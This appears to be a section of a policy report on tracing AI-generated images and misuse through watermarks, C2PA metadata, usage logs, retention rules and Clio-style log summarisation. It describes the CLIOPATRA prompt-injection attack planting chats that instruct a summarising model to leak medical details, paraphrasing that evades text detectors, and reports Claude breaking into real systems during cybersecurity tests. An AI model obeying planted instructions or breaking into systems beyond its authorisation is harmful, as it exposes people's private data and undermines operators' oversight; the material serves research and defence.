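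These audits counted labels, so they don't show how many files lost their records. A platform can keep a manifest and display nothing. An Adobe executive who helps lead C2PA told Indicator that some platforms read the data only for internal purposes. Other files had no manifest to lose, since Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to pictures from its own AI site. As IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains, Meta uses an older type of metadata, which Instagram recognised in some images and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. (IPTC is a standards body for the news industry.)

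Instagram labelled the smallest share in 2026, but it may be one of the better places to find an intact manifest. imgkey (2026) reports that Instagram keeps the manifest on most direct uploads through its official apps, whereas X strips metadata by default. imgkey is an anonymous site, so this claim deserves some caution. If it's right, a company tracing a picture would do better with a copy from Instagram than one from X, even if Instagram hadn't labelled it.

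### Marks in the pixels and the sound

A watermark in the picture itself doesn't depend on the platform keeping the metadata. SynthID's image version uses two neural networks, an encoder that makes tiny changes to a finished picture and a decoder that looks for them. Google trained the decoder on pictures that had been cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, so that the networks would learn patterns that survive such changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark for all its image models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Audio watermarks similarly change a sound wave by amounts too small for people to hear.

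Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday changes at random strengths and again at the harshest setting, and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares SynthID-O with two methods from Meta, WAM and VideoSeal 1.0, and one from Microsoft, InvisMark.

| Change to the marked picture | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | InvisMark |
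|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Quality changes, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.99% | about 90% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping | 99.98% | 84% | about 68% | 61% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 96% | 85% | about 23% |
| Several changes combined, harshest setting | 98.06% | 56% | 31% | about 7% |

Compression is a small problem for most of these methods, but cropping and rotation are much bigger ones. The doctor's copy, which people have screenshotted, trimmed and saved again, probably belongs in one of the bottom two rows. SynthID-O's results are strong even there, but Google ran the comparison itself and used its rivals' default settings. Google also didn't report results for the version that marks pictures in its own products.

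All these rates are for still images, even for VideoSeal, which was designed mainly for video but which Google tested on single pictures. The results don't give a separate rate for re-recording, such as photographing a screen or recording a sound played through a loudspeaker. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary marking code, lists re-recording among the things that marks should survive where technically feasible, but it sets no minimum detection rate.

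A false positive rate of 0.1% is stricter than the 1% common in tests of text watermarks, but still too loose for scanning a whole platform. To work out how surprising a score is, Gowal and colleagues avoid the bell-curve assumption. They compare the picture with a stored set of unmarked pictures and compute

p = (1 + K) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of stored pictures and K is how many of them score at least as high as the one under test. If 4 out of 9,999 do, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The smallest p that this set could ever give is 1 in 10,000, so nobody can use it to announce odds of one in a billion. The result is also only as good as the match between the stored pictures and the new one. The detector can decline to give a verdict when the evidence is unclear.

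Gowal and colleagues think perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible. They aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale for people without access to the watermarking software. They consider removal particularly easy when that software is public. Forgery is also a risk, as it is with text watermarks.

### AI-made, or made by whose AI?

The doctor might first try one of the many websites that claim to recognise AI images. These look for patterns that generators tend to leave behind, without relying on a deliberate mark. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and according to the EU's marking code, the technique is too immature to meet the law's quality requirements. Correctly identifying the picture as AI-made would help the doctor show people that no arrest took place, but it wouldn't show which company's generator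 was used, so no provider could report an incident on that basis alone.

A watermark can show which company's model made a file, provided that companies don't share the watermark. Google's partners can also use SynthID-O, so its mark on a picture may leave several candidates. To tell them apart, the mark can carry a message, as multi-bit text watermarks do. In SynthID-O, this message is 136 bits (ones and zeros) long.

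Reading the payload is harder than detecting the watermark. After everyday changes at random strengths, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly on average. If errors were independent, the chance of reading all 136 bits correctly would be 0.9959^136, or about 57%. At the harshest settings, where 98.07% of bits were correct, it would be about 7%. Errors probably cluster in the most damaged images, so the real share of intact payloads should be higher. A provider can also repeat a shorter message within the payload, which the test did not do. For example, a 20-bit number is enough to identify each of a million customers, and 136 bits can hold six copies of it.

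A readable mark may still identify the wrong company for a serious incident report. If the picture came from a small company's app built on another company's model, the manifest might name only the app, and the model's provider would need the app's developer to pass the complaint on. The marking code encourages signatories to record the name of the AI system and its provider, but treats the model and its version as details they "may" add.

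As with a translated leaflet, a mark may show only that the model handled the content. If someone asks an AI tool to remove a lamppost from a genuine photograph, the tool could return a marked picture that is otherwise real.

### Finding a lost record again

The hash in a C2PA manifest matches only an exact copy of the file, so it can't identify a cropped copy. C2PA therefore also allows what imgkey calls a soft binding, which links a picture to its record through a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers that summarises what the picture looks like, and a slightly cropped or compressed copy gives nearly the same numbers.

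For this to work, the provider has to keep its own copy of the manifest when it generates the picture. It can put a reference number for the manifest in the watermark, store a fingerprint of the picture with the manifest, or do both. When the doctor sends in her screenshot, the provider reads the number from the pixels or searches for the nearest fingerprint, and so finds its copy of the manifest that the social network removed. The manifest could give the time of creation and perhaps the model version, which might help the provider find the account in any usage logs.

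Google has explored combining fingerprints with SynthID, and Gowal and colleagues explain why the two methods complement each other. Damage to a watermark tends to cause misses, while fingerprint searches tend to return false matches, more often as the database grows. Requiring both would also expose many forgeries. If someone forges a Google watermark on a genuine photograph, Google's database should contain no matching fingerprint, because Google never generated the photograph.

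A growing database also costs more to store, so a provider would eventually have to delete old fingerprints. If it kept each one for a week, it would have deleted the relevant fingerprint a week before the doctor complained. The marking code makes fingerprinting optional and requires signatories that use it to limit how long they keep the data.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could give Grok, xAI's chatbot, a photograph of a real person and have it edit the image to undress that person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. Such harm could plausibly count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because it affects people's health or involves breaches of duties that protect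 fundamental rights.

The case came to light because people saw the images and reported them. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January 2026 after what it called "deeply concerning reports", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also says the inquiry followed widespread reports, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October. In June, an outside investigation found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok despite earlier promises to improve, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

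There is no public evidence that a watermark or signed record helped anyone discover that Grok was producing abusive images. Nobody needed either to identify the model, because Grok was producing the images on the same network where they spread. Either would have been more useful if the images had first appeared in a private chat group, where a victim might have had only an image and no idea which of dozens of apps had made it. Even then, someone would have had to recognise the image as abuse.

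### The legal duties to mark

The duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which led providers to watermark their text, also covers synthetic images, audio and video. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the dates after the July 2026 amendment. Systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December. The extension applied only to this marking duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Providers do not have to mark content that was already circulating before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although the Commission recommends it where feasible. The Grok images from last winter can therefore stay unmarked.

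The amendment also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms (Council of the EU, 2026). That should cover Grok on X.

The marking code asks signatories to use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video. It doesn't name a metadata format, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets its criteria. Signatories' detectors must be free, and open to the public if the public may come across the content. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a readable label in the file that shows whose detector to use. With such a label, the doctor wouldn't have to try one company's detector after another. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the section for providers. xAI was not among them in September 2026, but the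 legal duty still applies to it.

More detailed records would make tracing easier but could expose people. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected to a draft of the code, arguing that it is unclear what counts as personal data in signed metadata and that companies would handle such data inconsistently without explicit guidance.

As passed, California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool.

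China has required visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025. The metadata must include the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, and platforms must check uploaded files for it.

All these rules are mainly meant to help viewers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the aim as helping people recognise AI content and reducing the risk of deception. Any help in finding incidents is a by-product, and the marking code's privacy rules limit it. A signatory must delete content submitted to its detector as soon as the check is done, and can't use it for other purposes, apart from exceptions such as security and preventing abuse. A thousand people could check the fake arrest photograph without the provider noticing that they had all sent the same picture. Each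 person can download a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check, but the doctor still has to send hers to the company and explain what happened.

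## What usage logs can show, and how long they last

If the doctor sends her picture in, the company may be able to confirm that its image generator made it, but this won't show who requested the picture, when, or what they typed. The company's usage logs would show that, if it has them. Logs can also cover outputs that are too short or predictable to carry a watermark, such as a one-line command that deletes a database.

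### What a log entry shows

An API is a direct connection through which other companies' software can use a model. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. An investigator would ideally have all of these fields:

| Field | What it helps to answer | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
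| Account or API key | Whose access did the request use? | Someone may have stolen the key |
| Time | Did the request come before the harm? | The user may have saved the answer for weeks |
| Network address | Roughly where did the request come from? | It may belong to a company's server or a VPN |
| Model version | Which model goes in the report? | A product may switch between several |
| Prompt | What did the user ask for, and why? | The user may have lied about the purpose |
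| Output | Did the model write the text or code that investigators found? | The user may have changed it afterwards |
| Tool calls | What did the agent try to do on other computers? | An attempt may have failed |
| Classifier scores | Did a safeguard flag the request? | The classifier may not have run |

A tool call is a model's request for an action, such as running a command. Other software carries out the action and usually sends the result back to the model as new input. The provider can therefore often see the command and its result, even when the agent is working on a customer's computer, but it can't see anything else that happens there.

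The fields are much more useful together. If someone asked for a script an hour before it ran on a hospital's network, that looks suspicious. If someone pasted in the script an hour after it ran, they could be the hospital's own engineer asking what it does.

If a classifier never ran on an exchange, the lack of a high score in the logs doesn't show that the exchange was harmless. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Searching those exchanges for high scores would have found nothing, whatever people had typed. Anthropic would first have had to run the classifiers on the stored text.

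### Who holds the records

In a consumer chat app, the provider runs both the app and the model, so it can hold everything in the table, usually along with an email address. When a request comes through the API, the provider knows which customer's key was used, but the network address may be that of the customer's server rather than the user's device. Requests often include the whole conversation so far, so a single saved request can show much of what led up to it.

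When an incident involves a downstream provider's product, that company and the model's provider may have to combine their records. If a pupil gets dangerous instructions from a tutoring app, for example, the tutoring company knows the pupil's name, while the model's provider may have the prompt and output filed under the tutoring company's API key. The companies could match their records by a shared request number or, less reliably, by the time of the request. A downstream provider can also attach a coded identifier for each user to its requests. The model's provider could then find everything one pupil had asked without learning the pupil's name.

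Cloud companies that resell access to models may also hold usage records. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained data from its most capable models stays in Amazon's cloud if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. If the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS instead, Anthropic handles the retained data. An investigator who learns that a business used Claude through Amazon therefore still has to find out which service it used.

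The provider has the fullest view of the agents it runs itself for research, testing or internal work. It controls both the model and the software around it, and it needs no customer's permission to look at the records. But there may be hundreds of millions of records, and there is no customer to report problems.

### Searching backwards from a clue

A provider can scan its logs for trouble as requests come in. It can also search past logs using details an outsider supplies, such as a name, a time or a piece of text.

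A name works if the person used their own account with their real details. A time is rarely enough by itself. If a provider answers a billion requests a day, a ten-minute window contains about seven million of them. Adding a rare string of characters, such as the address of the computer that was attacked, could reduce that to a handful. (Police may be able to supply such details, and they have their own legal means of requesting records.)

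A search of usage logs can also miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records. This happened when Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer, and found in it a fourth incident, from January.

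The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is decent evidence that Anthropic has found the serious cases in those records, though the result depends on Claude's judgement of what other Claude models did. It also shows that Anthropic still had records of its own agents from about seven months earlier, much longer than it normally keeps business customers' requests.

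### Matching a text with stored outputs

Sometimes the provider has the suspect text itself, such as a script from a hacked computer. The simplest way to check whether the model produced it is to compare hashes, the same kind of short string that C2PA uses to check image data. The provider stores a hash of every output. If the script's hash matches a stored one, the model almost certainly produced exactly that script.

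Changing one comma in a program is enough to stop its hash from matching. A provider can get around this by hashing each line separately, so that unchanged lines still match. It would have to ignore common lines, which appear in millions of harmless programs.

A second method compares meaning. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed it in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023). It works much like a fingerprint search for pictures, but the provider compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The provider counts the suspect text as a match if its embedding is close enough to that of a stored output.

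"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" describes a model built to reword AI-generated text. Rewording cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, one of the existing detectors tested, from 70.3% to 4.6%. A search of a database of 15 million stored outputs found between 80% and 97% of the reworded passages, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts.

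At a billion outputs a day, a provider would produce 15 million in about 22 minutes. With so many texts to compare, it would need a stricter threshold to limit false matches, and would miss more real ones. But a match is easier to check than a watermark score, because an employee can compare the two texts side by side if the provider still has the original output. The method also needs no watermark and can work on code.

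As with a watermark, a match between a stored output and a suspect text may mean only that the model corrected a letter somebody else wrote, but the stored prompt would show whether that was the case. If the model produced the stored output after the suspect text began circulating, it can't have been the source of that text.

The main limit on these databases is how long the provider may keep people's words. Storage costs are unlikely to matter as much. If an average output takes up 1.6 kilobytes and its embedding another 1.5, a billion outputs a day would need about 3 terabytes, and 120 days of them would fit on roughly 20 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, not counting backups. Hashes of whole outputs take up only 32 bytes each, so a year of them would need about 12 terabytes.

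### Retention periods

The table summarises the companies' rules for keeping prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models with special rules, which in November 2026 were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. In Anthropic's consumer apps, deletion depends on the user's choices. Google's retention periods are from its 2025 policies.

| Service | Usual period | Exceptions |
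|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | No storage after the answer | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Claude Mythos and Fable, business customers | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary exemptions for some customers |
| Claude consumer apps | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
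| Gemini API | 55 days | |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |

Flagged content can last much longer. Under its 2025 consumer policy, Anthropic could keep flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. After two years, the company might still be able to show that a classifier had flagged a conversation, but not what the conversation was about.

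The five-year retention period for training data is of limited help in tracing a user, because Anthropic de-identifies the data by removing the link to a person. A match could show that Claude was involved without leading to an account.

### Zero data retention for the most capable models

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want such agreements because they handle other people's confidential information. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether to offer them for their most capable models.

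Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for those models on 9 June, on every platform. It argued that some attacks are only visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed Claude Fable 5 as unavailable to Bedrock customers until they switched on the "provider_data_share" setting. Because of the rule, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It didn't want to expose its private questions.

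In August, OpenAI previewed a safety system that works with zero data retention, whereas Anthropic requires data logs, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls the system Private Safety Processing. Prompts and responses stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or in encrypted form on OpenAI's, with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how severe it is, and the customer can choose whether to share more.

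Anthropic announced a similar system about two weeks later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software will scan a rolling window of that data and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention, mainly for their own internal work. The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default.

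Both systems are designed to catch misuse as it happens. They are much less helpful to a provider that receives a suspicious script from the police and wants to know whether its model wrote it. OpenAI might have an old alert in the right category but couldn't compare the script with any outputs, so it would need to ask the customer. A bank that suspects one of its employees has good reason to help, but a customer that caused the harm itself holds the keys and has good reason to wipe the records.

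### An incident discovered after 120 days

Suppose somebody uses a model through an API on 1 May to write a script, then runs the script to copy patient files from a hospital. The hospital notices on 29 August, 120 days later. Its investigators recover the script, and comments in the code make them suspect that a particular company's model wrote it.

If the provider keeps ordinary logs for 30 days, it deleted the prompt and the output on 31 May, 90 days before anyone knew to ask for them. Billing records probably still show that the account used the model on 1 May, and perhaps how much text the model processed. Those records might support other evidence, but thousands of other customers will have used the model on the same day.

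The provider might still have the conversation if a classifier flagged the request, or if the thief used a chat app and never deleted the chat. If the request came through a coding product, the company behind that product may have kept its own logs for longer.

The thief may also have used the model more than once. If they used it once a week from 1 May, there would have been 18 sessions by the time the hospital noticed, and the provider would still have logs of the last five. Those logs could be enough to identify the account and show that the model was involved, even though the log of the session that produced the script is gone. A 30-day log is therefore more useful for investigating a long campaign than a single request.

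Keeping everything for 120 days would have saved the evidence, but the provider would have to store four times as much of everyone's conversations and would need a good justification under privacy law. The provider could instead delete the text after 30 days and keep its hash for a year, along with the time, model version and account. In August, it could then match an unaltered copy of the script to the account. It still wouldn't have the prompt, which it would need for the root cause section of a serious incident report.

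An earlier warning would have helped more than any of this. If the hospital had contacted the provider on day 25, the provider would have had five days to stop the automatic deletion. Anthropic's rules for its most capable models allow this for data that is part of a safety investigation.

### Whether the monitoring flags enough

Companies keep flagged records longest, so weak monitoring also leads to lost evidence. If a dangerous conversation isn't flagged, nobody acts on it at the time, and the record may be deleted a month later.

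Outsiders find it hard to judge how good a company's monitoring is. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including tests of the automated monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

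The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, without testing the monitoring themselves, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. An unfavourable finding that Anthropic allowed to be published is fairly credible, though outsiders can't see the examples behind it.

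Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to this point. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave the company's general reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The post also announced that Anthropic had started to give a METR team employee-like access, so future reviewers may be able to examine the monitoring directly instead of relying on Anthropic's description.

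## Analysing logs without reading every conversation

A provider that handles a billion requests a day can't have employees read them all, and many users would strongly object if it tried, so it uses software to analyse the logs. Some programs summarise what large numbers of people are doing, without showing anybody the conversations. Others flag suspicious conversations, which an employee may then open. Summaries protect privacy much better, but some serious incidents involve a single user, whose conversation won't show up in the totals.

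### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented summarising system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
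2. Clio turns each answer into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that can match a suspect text with stored outputs. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups, putting each one in the group whose centre is nearest.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers from each remaining group, plus some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
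5. Another model scores each description from 1 to 5 for privacy. Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.

In a run on public data, for example, one player's question about when their Roblox crew should play ranked matches ended up in a group called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". An analyst would see that title and the group's size, but not the question.

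Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a billion conversations would cost about half a million dollars, so it makes sense that Anthropic runs it on samples.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed some of the drop to the test data, because Claude had written it and tended to be evasive about such topics.

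Employees also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones, which are more useful for finding incidents.

### Whether the summaries leak

In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions that analysts see. Claude scored the text for private information, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers.

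This is decent evidence that Clio rarely leaks by accident, but somebody could try to make it leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held invented medical chats mixed with real ones from a public dataset. Their attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the patient's disease.

The attacker plants near-identical chats, worded so that they will be grouped with the patient's chat. The attacker plants one fewer than the minimum group size, so adding the patient's chat makes the group just large enough to be kept. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the disease in its description. The attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker's confident answers were nearly always right.

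Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but extremely difficult in practice. The chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic, and Anthropic publishes the sampling dates only after a study is over. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also reports an outside audit, in which a team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from summaries that Anthropic was about to publish. The team couldn't identify users, but it did link one group to a popular open-source project.

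Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, and those researchers or their acquaintances could know enough to plant chats in advance. They seem right about the audit, since the Imperial team received finished summaries and could not plant chats. It is still unclear how many chats an attacker would need to get past the sampling on the live system.

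The attack matters most for results that Anthropic publishes. It matters much less when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, because the authorised staff who see those results can open the conversations anyway.

### What Clio has found

Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of misuse that Clio helped uncover. One was a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation. Other accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexual role-play, and others resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases after employees investigated.

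Clio is much less private when used for these safety searches than when used for research. Anthropic switches off two of its privacy protections by keeping small groups of conversations and skipping the final privacy check. Authorised staff can also trace a result back to individual accounts.

Clio can also reveal errors in other safeguards. Anthropic compared the flags from its 2024 classifiers with a separate harmfulness score for each group of conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. The method still applies to newer classifiers.

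None of the three misuse cases is obviously a serious incident under the AI Act. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as one example of extreme misuse. It also analyses only conversations, so even an alarming group of them doesn't show whether anybody got hurt.

A provider could use Clio to fill in the last item of a serious incident report, which covers related patterns such as near misses. But the wording of the provider's question can inflate the numbers. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor, so they should always allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic (2026) let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study about 250,000 conversations each, and found that these errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying chats. Some of the resulting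 groups of conversations described violations of Anthropic's rules, and the company passes such findings to its safety staff.

With agents, a long series of clicks that each look harmless can add up to something harmful. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method that Anthropic uses alongside Clio. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can judge the whole series.

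### Differential privacy and the single user

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead, usually by adding random noise to the results. Suppose a provider wants to publish a weekly count of users who asked for help making a nerve agent. With the right amount of noise, the published number would be almost as likely whether or not any particular person had asked.

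To state this exactly, take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that x contains one extra person's data. M is the method that turns a dataset into a published result. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the privacy.

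Now suppose the provider wants an alarm that sounds when one particular person's data is present. Let E be the set of results that set off the alarm. The left side is then the chance of an alarm when the person is there, which is the true positive rate. The probability on the right is the chance of an alarm when they aren't, which is the false positive rate. So

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate.

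With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the alarm would detect at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the weeks in which exactly one person asked about nerve agents. No other test could exceed this limit, because it applies whatever set of results triggers the alarm.

Many systems use a slightly weaker guarantee with a second number, δ (delta). *That which we call private* (2019) shows that this raises the limit by δ, but designers normally make δ tiny, so the difference is small. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that differential privacy is equivalent to limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections, so engineers can't remove the limit without losing the guarantee.

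The limit loosens quickly as more people are involved, because each additional person multiplies it by e^ε. The table gives results for a simple count with Laplace noise, a standard type, at ε = 1. Each user adds at most 1 to the count, and the alarm sounds when the published number exceeds 3.9.

| Users who asked | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

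A provider that publishes only privacy-protected totals would almost certainly notice ten people asking about nerve agents in the same week, but it would almost certainly miss a single person asking, even though one person may be enough to cause deaths.

### Private versions of Clio

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Clio with differential privacy, built at Google. It adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it counts the conversations in each group, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations.

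The researchers measured what share of the topics in an ordinary, Clio-style analysis also appeared in Urania's. It was 91% with the noise switched off, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. When a language model compared individual summaries, it rated the private ones better 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were more concise. But someone looking for incidents needs the missing topics more than concise summaries of the others.

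Even the strongest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee, because the ε values for its separate steps add up to 5. Since e^5 is about 148, the formula gives a limit of 148% at a 1% false positive rate, which rules nothing out. This doesn't show that anyone could detect a single conversation in Urania's output, but it does mean that Urania had already lost most topics well before reaching ε = 1. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so a user who has fifty similar conversations gets less protection. Liu and colleagues expect that better clustering could narrow the gap.

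Several other providers have built systems to summarise usage, but Annamalai and colleagues chose Clio for their attack because those systems lacked proper documentation. Outsiders can say very little about what they would catch.

### Classifiers first, then people

To find serious misuse by a single user, a provider has to let software or employees examine individual conversations. Usually, automated classifiers check all or most of the traffic, and employees can open only the conversations that classifiers or outside complaints have flagged.

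According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful files to find signs of trouble in ChatGPT conversations. Trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a more detailed investigation. If there is an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

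The first level can have several stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which classifiers that need little compute screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, counting both justified and mistaken refusals. This isn't the share that employees read, which providers don't appear to publish.

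Even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can flag more conversations than a provider can review. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve real planning of violence. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones. If a reviewer can assess 200 flags a day, the provider would need about 2,500 reviewers. It would probably raise the classifier's threshold for flagging instead, and miss more of the real cases.

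Published error rates are scarce too. The closest substitute is the outcome of appeals against bans. Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it overturned 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, or 3%. These figures exclude banned users who never appealed and harmful users whom Anthropic never banned.

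Automated tools most easily detect material that somebody has already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against hashes of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. Hash matching can't detect the first conversation in which someone plans a particular attack, because there is no earlier copy to match.

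Access rules at the second level can be strict. At Microsoft, authorised employees can open flagged prompts from its Azure OpenAI service only on secure workstations, after a manager approves the request. If the customer's service runs in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewer must be there too. Customers can apply for an exemption from this human review.

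### Secure hardware

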